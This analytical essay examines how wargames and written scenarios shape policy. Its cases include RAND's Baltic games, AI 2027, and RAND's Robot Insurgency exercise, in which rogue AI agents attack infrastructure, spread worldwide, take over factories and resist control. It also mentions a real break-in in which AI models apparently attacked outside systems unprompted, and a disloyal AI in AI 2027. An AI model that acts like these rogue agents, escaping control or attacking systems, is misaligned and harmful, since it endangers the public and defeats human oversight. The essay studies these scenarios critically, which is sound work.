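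An organiser could test a game's effect on beliefs without turning anyone away by tossing a coin to decide whether each player answers the questionnaire before or after the session. Only one group would have played when it answered, so the difference between the two groups' answers would be the effect of the game. About 240 players would give a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, though the effect would have to be somewhat larger because people in the same session influence each other. For comparison, RAND's first 52 runs had roughly 700 places. To learn whether the effect lasts, the organiser would have to delay some players' sessions by a few months and question everyone again before those sessions began.

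The same games could also test whether players are learning about the world or being influenced by the story. At the end of half the stolen-model sessions, chosen at random, the organisers could announce that the company had recovered the copy. In the other half, they could announce that the buyer had used it. Neither announcement gives any information about real AI companies. If players who heard the second one then rate a real theft as more likely than the other players do, the ending has changed their estimates without giving them evidence. The organisers should tell them this before they go home, and describe how the other sessions ended.

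## How results are reported and reach policy

Most people who learn the result of a game did not play in it, so nobody can explain to them afterwards how the other sessions ended. They get a briefing, a summary or a headline, which usually has little room for the premises behind the result.

A series of wargames that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015, about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, shows how results reach policy. The games had nothing to do with AI, but one number from them can be traced to a NATO summit because the organisers published their assumptions, critics attacked those assumptions in print, and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic quoted the result.

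### A war on a paper map

In March 2014, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, three RAND employees wondered what would happen if Russia attacked NATO's eastern members. They first guessed that NATO would win easily, according to Regnier's study *Preparing for War*, which draws on an interview with a RAND researcher. They found no good assessment to check the guess against, so a RAND director gave them a budget to produce one.

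About 30 people played in a game, roughly 20 for NATO and 10 for Russia. Six to ten RAND analysts translated their decisions into the terms of the rules. Players moved battalions and aircraft across a paper map divided into 10-kilometre hexagons. Each turn covered 12 hours, and the analysts used tables based partly on combat models to decide the outcome of fighting.

In the wargames described in Shlapak and Johnson's *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, NATO had about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up tanks. In the main comparison, 22 Russian ground battalions faced 12 of NATO's, seven of which were very light Estonian and Latvian units. Polish troops stayed behind to defend Poland. The designers also decided that Russia's goal was to divide the alliance by showing that it couldn't protect its most vulnerable members.

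In the games, Russian forces had reached or were entering Riga, Tallinn or both between 36 and 60 hours after the war began. NATO's infantry could not stop the Russian columns or retreat from them, and its aircraft did not have time to destroy enough of them. In further games, NATO had about seven brigades ready at the start, including three heavy armoured ones, which seemed enough to avoid losing in the first few days. At a briefing at the US Congress, recorded in the Helsinki Commission's *Baltic Security After the Warsaw NATO Summit* (2017), Johnson later put the total at 24 games. That total presumably includes the games with the stronger force, so it doesn't mean NATO lost 24 times from the same starting position.

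Everything that NATO's players tried changed the result by only about two 12-hour turns. RAND set the speed of Russian troops on an open road at five miles (eight kilometres) an hour. Tallinn is about 200 kilometres from the border by highway and Riga 210 to 275, so a column that met no resistance and never stopped would reach Tallinn in about 25 hours and Riga in 26 to 34. Both times fall within the third turn, which ends at 36 hours, and the fifth turn ends at 60.

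Regnier notes that NATO could have won in theory but never did with the forces it had. Its defeat is better explained by the opening forces than by anyone's choices. The players still contributed something, because they were experts looking for a plan that would save the capitals and found none that worked.

### What the design left out

The game had no diplomacy and covered only the Baltic region. NATO couldn't pressure Russia in the Arctic or the south, or threaten to punish it later. The game tested only whether NATO could physically stop Russia from taking the territory, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Shlapak and Johnson say in an endnote that they did not portray nuclear use in any game, although they sometimes restricted both sides' operations to represent leaders who feared escalation.

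Regnier argues that these choices left preparing for war as the only sensible response. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, made a similar point at the time. A designer who sees many Russian pieces on the map and no NATO ones will naturally recommend adding NATO pieces, and Kofman (2016), in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, warned that this may fix the wargame without solving the real problem. He also thought Russia's assigned goal made little sense, because Russia could embarrass NATO with far less effort by seizing a farmhouse on the Estonian border and waiting to see whether anyone would fight over it.

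The organisers replied a month later in *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016). They agreed that an invasion was unlikely but considered it plausible enough, and its consequences bad enough, to plan for. They added that a government can't base its defences on guesses about an opponent's intentions. This is a good defence of studying the invasion but a weaker one of the proposed seven brigades, because a game without diplomacy or retaliation can't show whether the brigades would deter Russia better than either.

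The assumptions didn't all favour RAND's conclusion. Regnier describes the road speed as a deliberate underestimate, meant to make the result more credible, and Kofman expected Russia to attack with a force several times larger. But another critic thought the game made the Russians too fast, because their army depends on railways and would have to halt for supplies. When the organisers tested the seven brigades, they gave Russia a force 60 to 80 per cent larger than in the original games, to allow for a Russian build-up in response. They told audiences at the Pentagon and in Europe about this but forgot to mention it in the public report, where it would have helped their case.

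### How "60 hours" lost its conditions

The public report was 16 pages long, with the key findings on the first page, and it became one of RAND's most downloaded. "Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned: How Russia Defeats NATO" is a shorter article by the same authors, and RAND also promoted a video (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) in *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO*. Accounts, some more careful than others, soon appeared in Small Wars Journal (2016), The Washington Times (2016) and The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming the Defense of the Baltics*.

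| Account | Result as described | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Report by Shlapak and Johnson | Russian forces took at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both | |
| Small Wars Journal | They were at the doors of Tallinn or Riga within 36 to 60 hours | Nothing important |
| Page for the video by Shlapak and Johnson | They could reach Tallinn and Riga in less than 60 hours | The outskirts disappeared, and so did the slowest case |
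| The Washington Times | They could overrun NATO's defences and be in Riga or Tallinn in under three days | Arriving at a city became being in it |
| The Dupuy Institute | They could effectively overrun Latvia and Estonia in as few as 60 hours | The longest time became the shortest, and two suburbs became two countries |
| Regnier | The Baltic countries could fall under Russian control within 36 hours | The fastest case became the result, and Lithuania fell too |

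The last row comes from the introduction to Regnier's own study, so even a critic who knew the game in detail made the result more dramatic by shortening it. Reaching a capital is very different from controlling a country. Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv within days in February 2022 but never took the city.

Regnier also traces how the result reached policymakers. RAND briefed the Pentagon and later NATO's international staff, and NATO's secretary general sent the report to every member country's ambassador. At a House of Representatives hearing in February 2016, a member mentioned the 60-hour figure and asked how to meet RAND's recommendations. General Philip Breedlove, then NATO's top commander, replied that a study's findings are "tied a lot to how you've been given the problem". But three years later, he and a former NATO deputy secretary general cited the same game in a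 report calling for stronger deterrence in the Baltics.

Some politicians presented the game as a more exact method than it was. In March 2017 the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces introduced Shlapak as co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming and said that by gaming "we mean modeling". That description fits the combat tables fairly well, but it leaves out the 30 people whose plans were judged using the tables. Some congressional staff had a better chance to see the part people played, because they took part that month in an informal version of the game that RAND led at the Helsinki Commission (2017).

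### Seven brigades and four battalions

At its Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO decided to send four multinational battalions, one to each Baltic state and one to Poland. Together they had about 4,000 soldiers, roughly one brigade. RAND had called for seven brigades, though not all stationed there permanently, since the light ones could fly in during the week of warning. The three armoured brigades alone would have meant about 15,000 soldiers. The United States separately planned to add one armoured brigade in Europe. Governments accepted the need for more troops in the region, but not for a force large enough to stop an invasion.

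It is unclear how much of this the game caused. Appleget, Kline and Wirtz (2018), in *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?*, write that the game "certainly helped inspire" a $3.4 billion American request for European defence. They date the request to within weeks of the report, but according to The Washington Times, RAND released the report on the same day that Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the new resources. The published report can't have caused the request, because a budget takes longer than a day to prepare. RAND's briefings at the Pentagon might have contributed, since they had begun about two years earlier.

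NATO was also under pressure from the Baltic governments, which had been asking for allied troops since at least 2012, and Latvia's defence minister said that NATO already knew about the weakness. France's ambassador to NATO described the summit decision as a compromise between the Baltic requests and the risk of provoking Russia. The moderator of the Helsinki Commission briefing said the study "certainly shaped thinking" before the summit, but he was introducing one of its authors.

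Regnier calls direct influence "particularly elusive" and argues only that the game gave people who wanted a deployment an authority to cite and kept the debate focused on troops. This is plausible but hard to test, because she counts sceptics who mentioned the game among those who spread its message. She also describes a similar exercise by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with 50 senior American and European officials. It reached similar results but offered insights instead of firm recommendations, and it had less influence. This may be because RAND gave a precise number and made a precise request, although RAND also ran many more games and testified about them.

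### From premise to headline

The same thing could happen to the stolen-model game. Suppose the organisers write in the briefing that no agency can trace a stolen model within 48 hours, because the company kept poor records of who used its servers. Eight groups play, and none finds the model in time.

For a memorable opening, the report uses a short, true sentence, "In all eight games, the government failed to trace the model within 48 hours." But the briefing fixed this result, so no group could have produced a different one. A journalist then leaves out the company's poor records, which take a whole sentence to explain, and writes "The US cannot trace a stolen AI model in 48 hours." That claim would be false for any company with better records.

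The eight sessions then start to look like eight confirmations of the result. Mueller and colleagues considered their many runs with varied players a strength, and they were a good test of whether the result depended on who was playing. They make it unlikely that NATO lost because one team blundered. But every run used the same road speed and the same Russian goal, so changing the players couldn't test those premises. If the 48 hours are wrong, all eight games are wrong in the same way.

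Finally, the report turns the players' wishes into recommendations. Most groups tell the notetaker they wish they had a national tracing unit, and the report recommends one. No group had to give up anything to pay for the unit, and none played a game with it, so the players may have been wrong about how useful it would be. RAND handled this step better in its Baltic work because it ran games with the stronger force.

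Cost estimates can also lose their conditions when they are summarised. RAND estimated that three armoured brigades and their supporting units would cost $2.7 billion a year to operate, and up to $13 billion to equip if everything had to be bought new. Appleget and colleagues give the $2.7 billion as the annual cost of the whole seven-brigade deployment and don't mention the equipment, which makes the plan look cheaper than RAND estimated.

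Summaries can distort results without anyone being dishonest, because every summary leaves something out and the writer keeps what seems most striking. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) notes that some organisations have also distorted results deliberately, by changing a game's rules to influence its outcome and leaking results that suited them.

### The vice president reads a scenario

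A written scenario can reach an official without going through any of these steps, as novels and films have before. Dougherty writes in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack, interested President Clinton in bioterrorism and prompted the creation of a national medical stockpile. President Reagan became interested in computer hacking after seeing the film *WarGames*.

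The clearest public evidence that a senior official read AI 2027 is a remark by Vice President JD Vance. Ross Douthat of The New York Times interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later, the Times released Douthat's interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). When Douthat brought up his previous guest's warnings, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't give its title, but it was almost certainly AI 2027, which had come out the month before.

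Vance expected AI to affect jobs relatively slowly and did not adopt the scenario's view of how fast it would change the world. He compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left America with more bank tellers than before. He worried more about teenagers attached to chatbots and about a world without cybersecurity. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

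People who hoped the scenario would build support for a pause could find this answer discouraging, since Vance raised the Chinese threat as the reason not to stop, or encouraging, since a vice president did not rule a pause out. His remark is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but almost no evidence that it changed policy there. The interview doesn't show how much the scenario influenced his answer. American officials had worried about losing technological races to China for years before AI 2027 came out, and nobody recorded what Vance thought about a pause before he read it.

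### A memo from 2028

Investors reacted within a day to another AI scenario, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which the investment research firm Citrini Research and co-author Alap Shah published on Sunday 22 February 2026. Written as a memo from June 2028, it imagines that AI has displaced masses of office workers, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the scenario, defaults on mortgages and private-equity loans spread the damage further (Reuters, *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral*, 2026).

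Share prices fell on the Monday. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason and noted that it clearly said it was not a prediction. Another columnist, at TheStreet Pro, wrote that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. The columnist agreed that the tariff news had hurt the market but thought fear of AI had hurt it more. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

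The evidence supports saying that the memo partly caused the fall, but not much more. Investors were already nervous, and the memo was not the only alarming text they could have read. Earlier that month, Matt Shumer, an AI executive, had also published an essay comparing the moment to the weeks before the pandemic, which Fortune (2026) reported had 85 million views on X. Comparing businesses that the memo described as victims, such as delivery apps, with similar businesses that it left out could help separate the causes. Tariffs should affect both groups about equally, so a larger fall among the businesses in the memo would suggest that the memo contributed.

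Even a clear effect on prices would not make the scenario more likely to come true. A trader who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell, expecting others to believe it. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within the week that could help investors judge the memo's economics, but they had already traded on the memo by then.

The memo describes an economic crisis, and it could also contribute to a smaller one even if its scenario is wrong. An article in Fortune (2026) described experts' fears that panics over unverified stories could slow economic growth.

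### Warnings that nobody used

These cases could make games and scenarios look more powerful than they are, because people write studies about the ones that drew attention. Most results are forgotten, including some that later look accurate. Officials and researchers ran several prominent pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19, but these had little effect on the response, even though Dougherty writes that they often "eerily predicted" both the events and the obstacles the government would face.

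Dougherty, who worked on defence strategy at the Pentagon before joining CNAS, blames organisers for inviting people who already agree with one another or who have no power to act. Dougherty also faults them for relaxing once play ends, when sponsors are most willing to listen, and then reducing a gripping day to a few bland slides. Players may also resist the lesson. In Urban Outbreak 2019, a Naval War College game about an epidemic, some disputed parts of the scenario that didn't match their experience, even when experts in the room vouched for those parts, and then overlooked useful help.

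An exercise can also have a powerful sponsor and still be forgotten. In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, who led American forces in the Middle East, held a game called Desert Crossing to examine what would happen if a government collapsed after an American invasion. The players came from the agencies that would have to deal with the aftermath. They concluded that removing a regime might not bring stability, that neighbouring states could exploit the disorder, and that agencies had to plan together before the fighting started. Zinni ordered such planning but made little progress before he left in 2000. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, almost none of the players were still at Zinni's old command, according to Appleget and colleagues.

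Sometimes an adversary learns more from an exercise than the side that ran it. In a 1932 exercise with real ships, Admiral Harry Yarnell approached Hawaii through bad weather and launched 152 aircraft in a mock attack on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning. American officers argued about his success and did not change the defences enough. Japanese observers also reported on the exercise, and a 1936 study at Japan's war college proposed opening a war with a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor.

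Hindsight makes these failures look worse than they were. The Pentagon runs many games, and some will resemble later events by chance. An official in 2019 had no way of knowing which of the warnings on file would come true, and nobody has counted the ones that didn't. The Baltic result also had advantages that Desert Crossing lacked, because three allied governments already wanted what it recommended and could ask for it at an upcoming summit. A game about AI theft would probably have the most influence on policy if it appeared while Congress was already writing a bill on it.

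Dougherty's main remedy is to tell better stories, for example by describing the frustrated commander whose offensive stalled for lack of supplies rather than reporting that logistics were an issue. He warns against overselling, but allows organisers to "push the envelope" when ignoring a warning would be dangerous enough. Better stories might have helped the pandemic exercises, but they would also make a mistaken premise more persuasive, such as the infection rate assumed in the Dark Winter smallpox exercise.

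## Checking an exercise for its built-in assumptions

Organisers should look for mistaken premises before they refine the story. The table lists the steps in order. Anyone with the published report can list the premises, mark them and compare them with the findings. The other steps require the organisers' help or a budget. The costs are rough estimates for a small exercise like one of RAND's.

| Step | Cost | Fault it catches |
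|---|---|---|
| List the premises | Half a day for one reader | Assumptions nobody noticed |
| Mark each as evidence, guess or convenience | A day or two, with some expert help | Guesses that look like facts |
| Mark the findings that follow from a premise alone | Half a day | Premises reported as findings |
| Reverse the weightiest premise and run again | As many sessions as before | Results that depend on one assumption |
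| Have a team with different views write its own version | Several weeks and a second budget | Assumptions the whole team shares |
| Ask absent parties what they would have done | A week or two of interviews | Behaviour the organisers invented for them |
| Publish the materials | A few days' editing, and future players may read them | Errors that insiders missed |
| Measure beliefs before, after and months later, against a comparison group | A few hundred participants and a long wait | Effects on beliefs that are imaginary or soon fade |

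Listing an exercise's premises is hard because people rarely notice assumptions they share. Most critics of AI 2027, for example, overlooked the premise about weak defences that Vitalik Buterin pointed out. A reader can search more systematically by going through the exercise's question, storyline, roles, players, rules and report, and asking at each point what the players could not have changed.

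A premise counts as evidence if the organisers can point to data or a precedent for it, as a guess if they believe it but can't support it, and as a convenience if it is there because the game needs it, such as a crisis that fits into two hours. Conveniences are harmless unless somebody draws a conclusion from them. A reader can spot a finding that follows from a premise alone by asking whether the organisers could have written it before anyone played.

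### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The players act as the president's security advisers. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. An intelligence assessment describes similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible.

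As in RAND's other exercises, fictional staffs supply courses of action for the players to discuss. In Smith and colleagues' summary of this turn, the government considers both military options against the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

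Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who attend such meetings, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied greatly between sessions. Eleven of the twelve players in the third session were analysts, nine of them junior. All eleven players in the fourth session were current or former officials.

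Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly, because players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. In all, players wanted seven capabilities and five plans, or "playbooks". These include a back channel to China and rules for fighting an AI, as well as the faster analysis, sturdier infrastructure and response plan.

### Sorting its premises from its findings

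The main premises are easy to find, because Smith and colleagues describe the scenario clearly. Other readers might classify some of them differently.

| Premise | Basis | Conclusion it affects |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can spread worldwide and resist control | Guess | Present defences would fail |
| Nobody can identify the attacker at first | Evidence, since tracing a cyberattack can take weeks | The government needs faster attribution |
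| A week later, the government knows the answer | Convenience | The United States should work with China |
| The agents never communicate | Convenience | Officials need to understand an AI's motives |
| Defences are about as weak as today's | Evidence, over 12 to 18 months | Infrastructure needs strengthening |
| American security officials decide what to do | Convenience | The government should acquire new capabilities |

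Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people might lose control of AI, but say they "chose to lean into" that risk because it could be so large. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has since provided some evidence that AI models can attack outside systems without being instructed to, but worldwide spread and captured factories are still guesses.

The exercise's conclusion about attribution was partly built into its design. The briefing withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so any group would have discussed it. But the players could have chosen the same response for every possible attacker, so the differences between their responses are a finding. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible,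 they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help.

In the second turn, every group then learned that a rogue AI was responsible. No group had to act on proof that China had done it, so players only stated what they would do in that case. The choice of culprit also makes early restraint towards China look wise, when it might have looked like a dangerous delay if China had been responsible.

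Players also identified measures that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. The better these measures work, the less the government depends on quick attribution. Hugging Face, for example, contained its far smaller break-in before OpenAI traced it. The exercise had no way to test how well the measures would work.

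The conclusion that present capabilities would be inadequate mostly follows from the exercise's premises. Smith and colleagues nearly say this when they attribute the players' pessimism about a rogue AI to how far it had spread in the scenario. They also include that condition in their short online summary, whereas most accounts of RAND's Baltic games left out the conditions behind the results.

Two of the seven capabilities, a targeted shutdown of vulnerable machines and ways to deter hostile states, resemble options the government was already considering in the first turn. The players themselves added doubts about whether a shutdown would work. They pointed out that the government has little ability to switch off selected systems and would need foreign companies' help with imported robots. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, in case an attacker had taken over the software.

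The most informative findings are those the briefing didn't suggest. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and their members disagreed over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so officials would need another way to communicate. All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, so it would be useful to know why only one asked how everyone would communicate.

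Smith and colleagues disclose more than most organisers. They give the composition of each group, explain how they chose participants, usually say how many groups raised a point, and name their donors and reviewers. A footnote mentions small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, made to sharpen the discussion. But they don't describe those changes, print the staffs' courses of action or list what each group finally recommended. Readers therefore can't tell which ideas came from the staff papers, or compare the session full of officials with the one full of junior analysts. RAND presumably has the notes to make that comparison quickly.

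RAND also plans to change some of the premises. In future runs, players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or may face the same attack after the country has invested in stronger infrastructure. If players who can trace the attack do no better than those who can't, the case for buying that capability becomes much weaker. But the most important premise is that a rogue AI is to blame and is already almost impossible to contain. Four more sessions in which China was to blame, or in which the agents could be contained, would need about 50 people for two hours each.

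### The arithmetic of repeated runs

When RAND repeats a scenario, "each run adds data", as Girven puts it, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose several runs all end the same way. If the other ending has a chance *p* in each run, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For four runs, that is 1 − 0.473, or about 53 per cent. An ending with that chance in each run would be absent from all four runs one time in twenty.

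| Runs that all end the same way | The other ending could still have a chance of up to |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 52 | 6% |
| 400 | 0.7% |

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China, but by this calculation about half of similar groups might not want one. When two of the four groups raised a point, such as the public's reaction, the true share of similar groups that would raise it could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The ten runs that Shenk and colleagues report for the AI-generated virus allow firmer conclusions. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. RAND's sessions had the same organisers, and some participants recommended others, so the four sessions provide somewhat less information than four unrelated ones would.

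Running a game more times reduces chance error but does not test its premises. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that rogue AI agents would be as hard to contain as the scenario assumes. After 400 runs with the same result, the sponsor would know almost exactly how players respond to such agents, but there would still be a 30 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong. RAND has run hundreds of its AGI games, and some of that effort could go into varying the premises instead.

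### A wargame that varied its assumptions

The best public model for checking an exercise's built-in assumptions is a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, by the Washington think tank CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of the game. Three used the version the researchers considered most likely, and the other 21 changed one or more of its assumptions.

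| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | Two clear Chinese defeats and a stalemate leaning against China |
| Pessimistic | A key American missile can't hit ships, often with other setbacks | A few clear Chinese defeats, otherwise stalemates |
| Optimistic | Several assumptions favour the defenders | Clear Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan stands alone | The United States and Japan stay out | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
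| "Ragnarok" | Japan refuses the use of its bases, and American bombers can't operate | Chinese victory |

The team identified 25 assumptions that could each take two values, which gives about 33.5 million combinations. It varied those that were most uncertain and likely to matter most. The team recognized the importance of one assumption only after playing several games. The United States has thousands of long-range JASSM-ER missiles, but public documents don't make clear whether they can hit a moving ship. The team had assumed that they could, but it then assumed in all the pessimistic runs that they couldn't. In those runs, China landed more troops and held more territory, but it never won outright.

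The team behind the Ragnarok game designed it to find out what would overturn their own main result, that an invasion would probably fail if Taiwan resisted and the United States intervened. Few organisers try to overturn their own conclusions. For Robot Insurgency, the equivalent would be a version in which the players never learn who attacked them and the country survives anyway.

The runs also show why organisers shouldn't guess which side an assumption favours. In the base version, about 7 per cent of supersonic anti-ship missiles hit their targets, compared with 27 per cent of missiles in past attacks on alert, defended warships. Raising the figure to 25 per cent helped the defenders overall, even though it also made American ships more vulnerable, because China had far more ships exposed.

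Cancian and colleagues distinguish between what they learned from playing the game and what they built into it. For example, they say China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan, but explain that this comes from their modelling and not from play. They also point out that in one game, the Chinese player tried to defend the coast and invade at the same time, and lost the entire invasion fleet in a single turn. Anyone who saw only that game would have drawn badly wrong conclusions.

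The study has weaknesses too. Most of the pessimistic runs changed several assumptions at once, so the effect of each is hard to isolate, and the team doesn't claim to have done so. The study counts 19 pessimistic runs in one place and 18 in another, and it reports 13 stalemates but classifies only 12. According to the summary, the same rules applied throughout, but a later chapter mentions slight changes. None of these slips threatens the main result, and outsiders can find them only because the team published so much.

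Cancian and colleagues never varied the assumption that Taiwan fights. If Taiwan surrendered at once there would be no war to play, so they treat its morale as outside the study and say so on an early page. That is the right way to handle a premise that a game can't test, but someone else then has to study Taiwanese morale, because the 24 runs provide no information about it.

Escalation decisions weren't part of the game either, but later games included them. In a game by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by The Republic of Agora (2024), teams used nuclear weapons in eight cases. In seven of these, a Chinese team used them first when it faced defeat on Taiwan. The organisers attribute this partly to their own model of the conventional war, and warn that a game that fully represented political leaders might produce a different frequency of nuclear use. CSIS's *Report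 Launch* discusses 26 more runs about a blockade, an alternative to the invasion assumed in the first game.

### Bringing in people who disagree

A team can reverse only the premises it has noticed, so another team should also write its own version of the exercise. Taiwan wargames give an idea of how much the choice of team can matter. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024) compares games from 2016 to 2023, with results ranging from a swift Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. The games had different objectives, and the military balance changed over those years, so the designers' views explain only part of the range. But a minister who had seen only one of these games would not have known how widely the results varied.

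The second team has to hold different views from the first. CFG consulted experts and also met regularly with other scenario writers so they could criticise each other's work, which is good for catching mistakes. But people who meet regularly tend to come to expect the same future, so a sponsor who wants a different view should look outside that group. For Robot Insurgency, a team of power-station engineers or sceptics of rapid AI progress would be better than another AI policy institute.

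Military wargamers give similar advice about sponsors. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) recommend that an independent board examine a game's assumptions, design, play and analysis. They also say that the organisers' own side should be able to lose, and that sponsors may play the enemy but should not play their own side or judge the moves. The group took three warning signs from the study of scientific fraud: people who think they already know the answer, career pressure, and experiments that aren't expected to give exactly the same result when repeated. It found all three in wargaming, but notes that they don't prove anyone has cheated.

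The same group tells organisers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the results, but not to let those preconceptions drive the design. Doing both is hard for an organiser who depends on the sponsor for the next contract. An outside board helps most here, provided the sponsor doesn't choose its members.

Consulting absent parties takes less effort than including them all in the exercise, and much less than Cairns and Wright's eight-stage method. After Robot Insurgency, RAND could ask a few electricity companies how long a selective shutdown would take, and former Chinese officials whether Beijing would answer the call. Some of them might not know, or might prefer not to say. Green and Armstrong's experiments also suggest using a short role-play instead of a questionnaire.

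Publishing the briefing would spoil the exercise for future players, which is a problem for an organisation that reuses its scenarios. RAND could show the briefing to outside reviewers now and publish it after the last run. Organisers can also delay measuring players' beliefs if they make no claims about them, and Smith and colleagues make none. An organiser who claims that an exercise changed officials' minds needs a comparison group.

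### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that people who propose AI policies test them by writing a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, they should ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their own interests. If they can't write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

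The method can expose a slogan with no plan behind it. Someone who wants America to "beat China" to AGI has to say what America would do with its lead in the following year, before China catches up. The team found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance that didn't exist. So it added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop them.

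Another of the project's examples shows the method's main weakness. The team tests legal liability for AI companies by adding it to the AI 2027 scenario, where it makes no difference when OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. But the team wrote that scenario, and its main problems are a close race and a disloyal AI. Liability would look much better in a story about careless companies and injured customers. The team concedes that people may reject the scenario, and regards the resulting argument as part of the benefit. A proposal should therefore be tested in scenarios by writers who disagree about the danger, because a test in one team's scenario mostly measures whether the proposal suits that team's view of the future.

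The AI Futures Project also admits that readers can get stuck on a scenario's details, writers can become overconfident, and both may plan too much around one story. It recommends policies that would work in many futures, and accepts that a good story is not enough to justify a policy.

One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails with leaders such as President Trump, who may act on ego or whim. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog was that a plan can depend on irrational behaviour if its author gives reasons to expect it. This is sensible, but it replaces an unstated assumption with a guess about one person's character, which may be the least reliable part of the plan.

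Critics of the project's later plan, AI 2040, raise two further problems. The forum post *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* argues that readers can't tell which parts are predictions and which are hopes. It also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Detecting dangerous AI progress, it argues, is more like waiting for quarrelling experts to agree that a launch may have happened. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked what the plan's downsides would be if AI advanced more slowly than the team expects. The writers could address both problems with little effort by labelling each major event as a prediction, a hope or a convenience, and by writing a second story in which the policy goes ahead but the danger never comes.

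### When a one-sided exercise is fair

An exercise can reasonably fix the crisis, and even the enemy's moves, when its purpose is to practise or test a response. In two exercises described by CNAS (2024), the organisers scripted a limited Chinese nuclear strike on American military targets and then let both sides play freely for two or three turns. They wanted to know how well the United States could manage the aftermath, and if they had waited for a Chinese player to order the strike, the day might have ended before they could find out. They put China slightly ahead in the war in one exercise and slightly behind in the other.

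Teaching can also justify a fixed crisis. Shamir and colleagues ran their European exercises to help senior officials engage with AI risks in practice, and a session in which nothing went wrong would have taught the officials little. Cancian and colleagues also accept games that deliberately stress a plan or shake officers out of complacency, but warn that the results don't show what is most likely to happen.

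A one-sided exercise still has to let the players' choices matter. If a hospital runs a drill for losing its scheduling software, its managers can set the cause, start time and length of the failure in advance. But they shouldn't also decide that the paper backup will fail, or they will learn nothing about the backup. They also can't use the drill to argue that software failures deserve more money than floods, because they haven't drilled for a flood.
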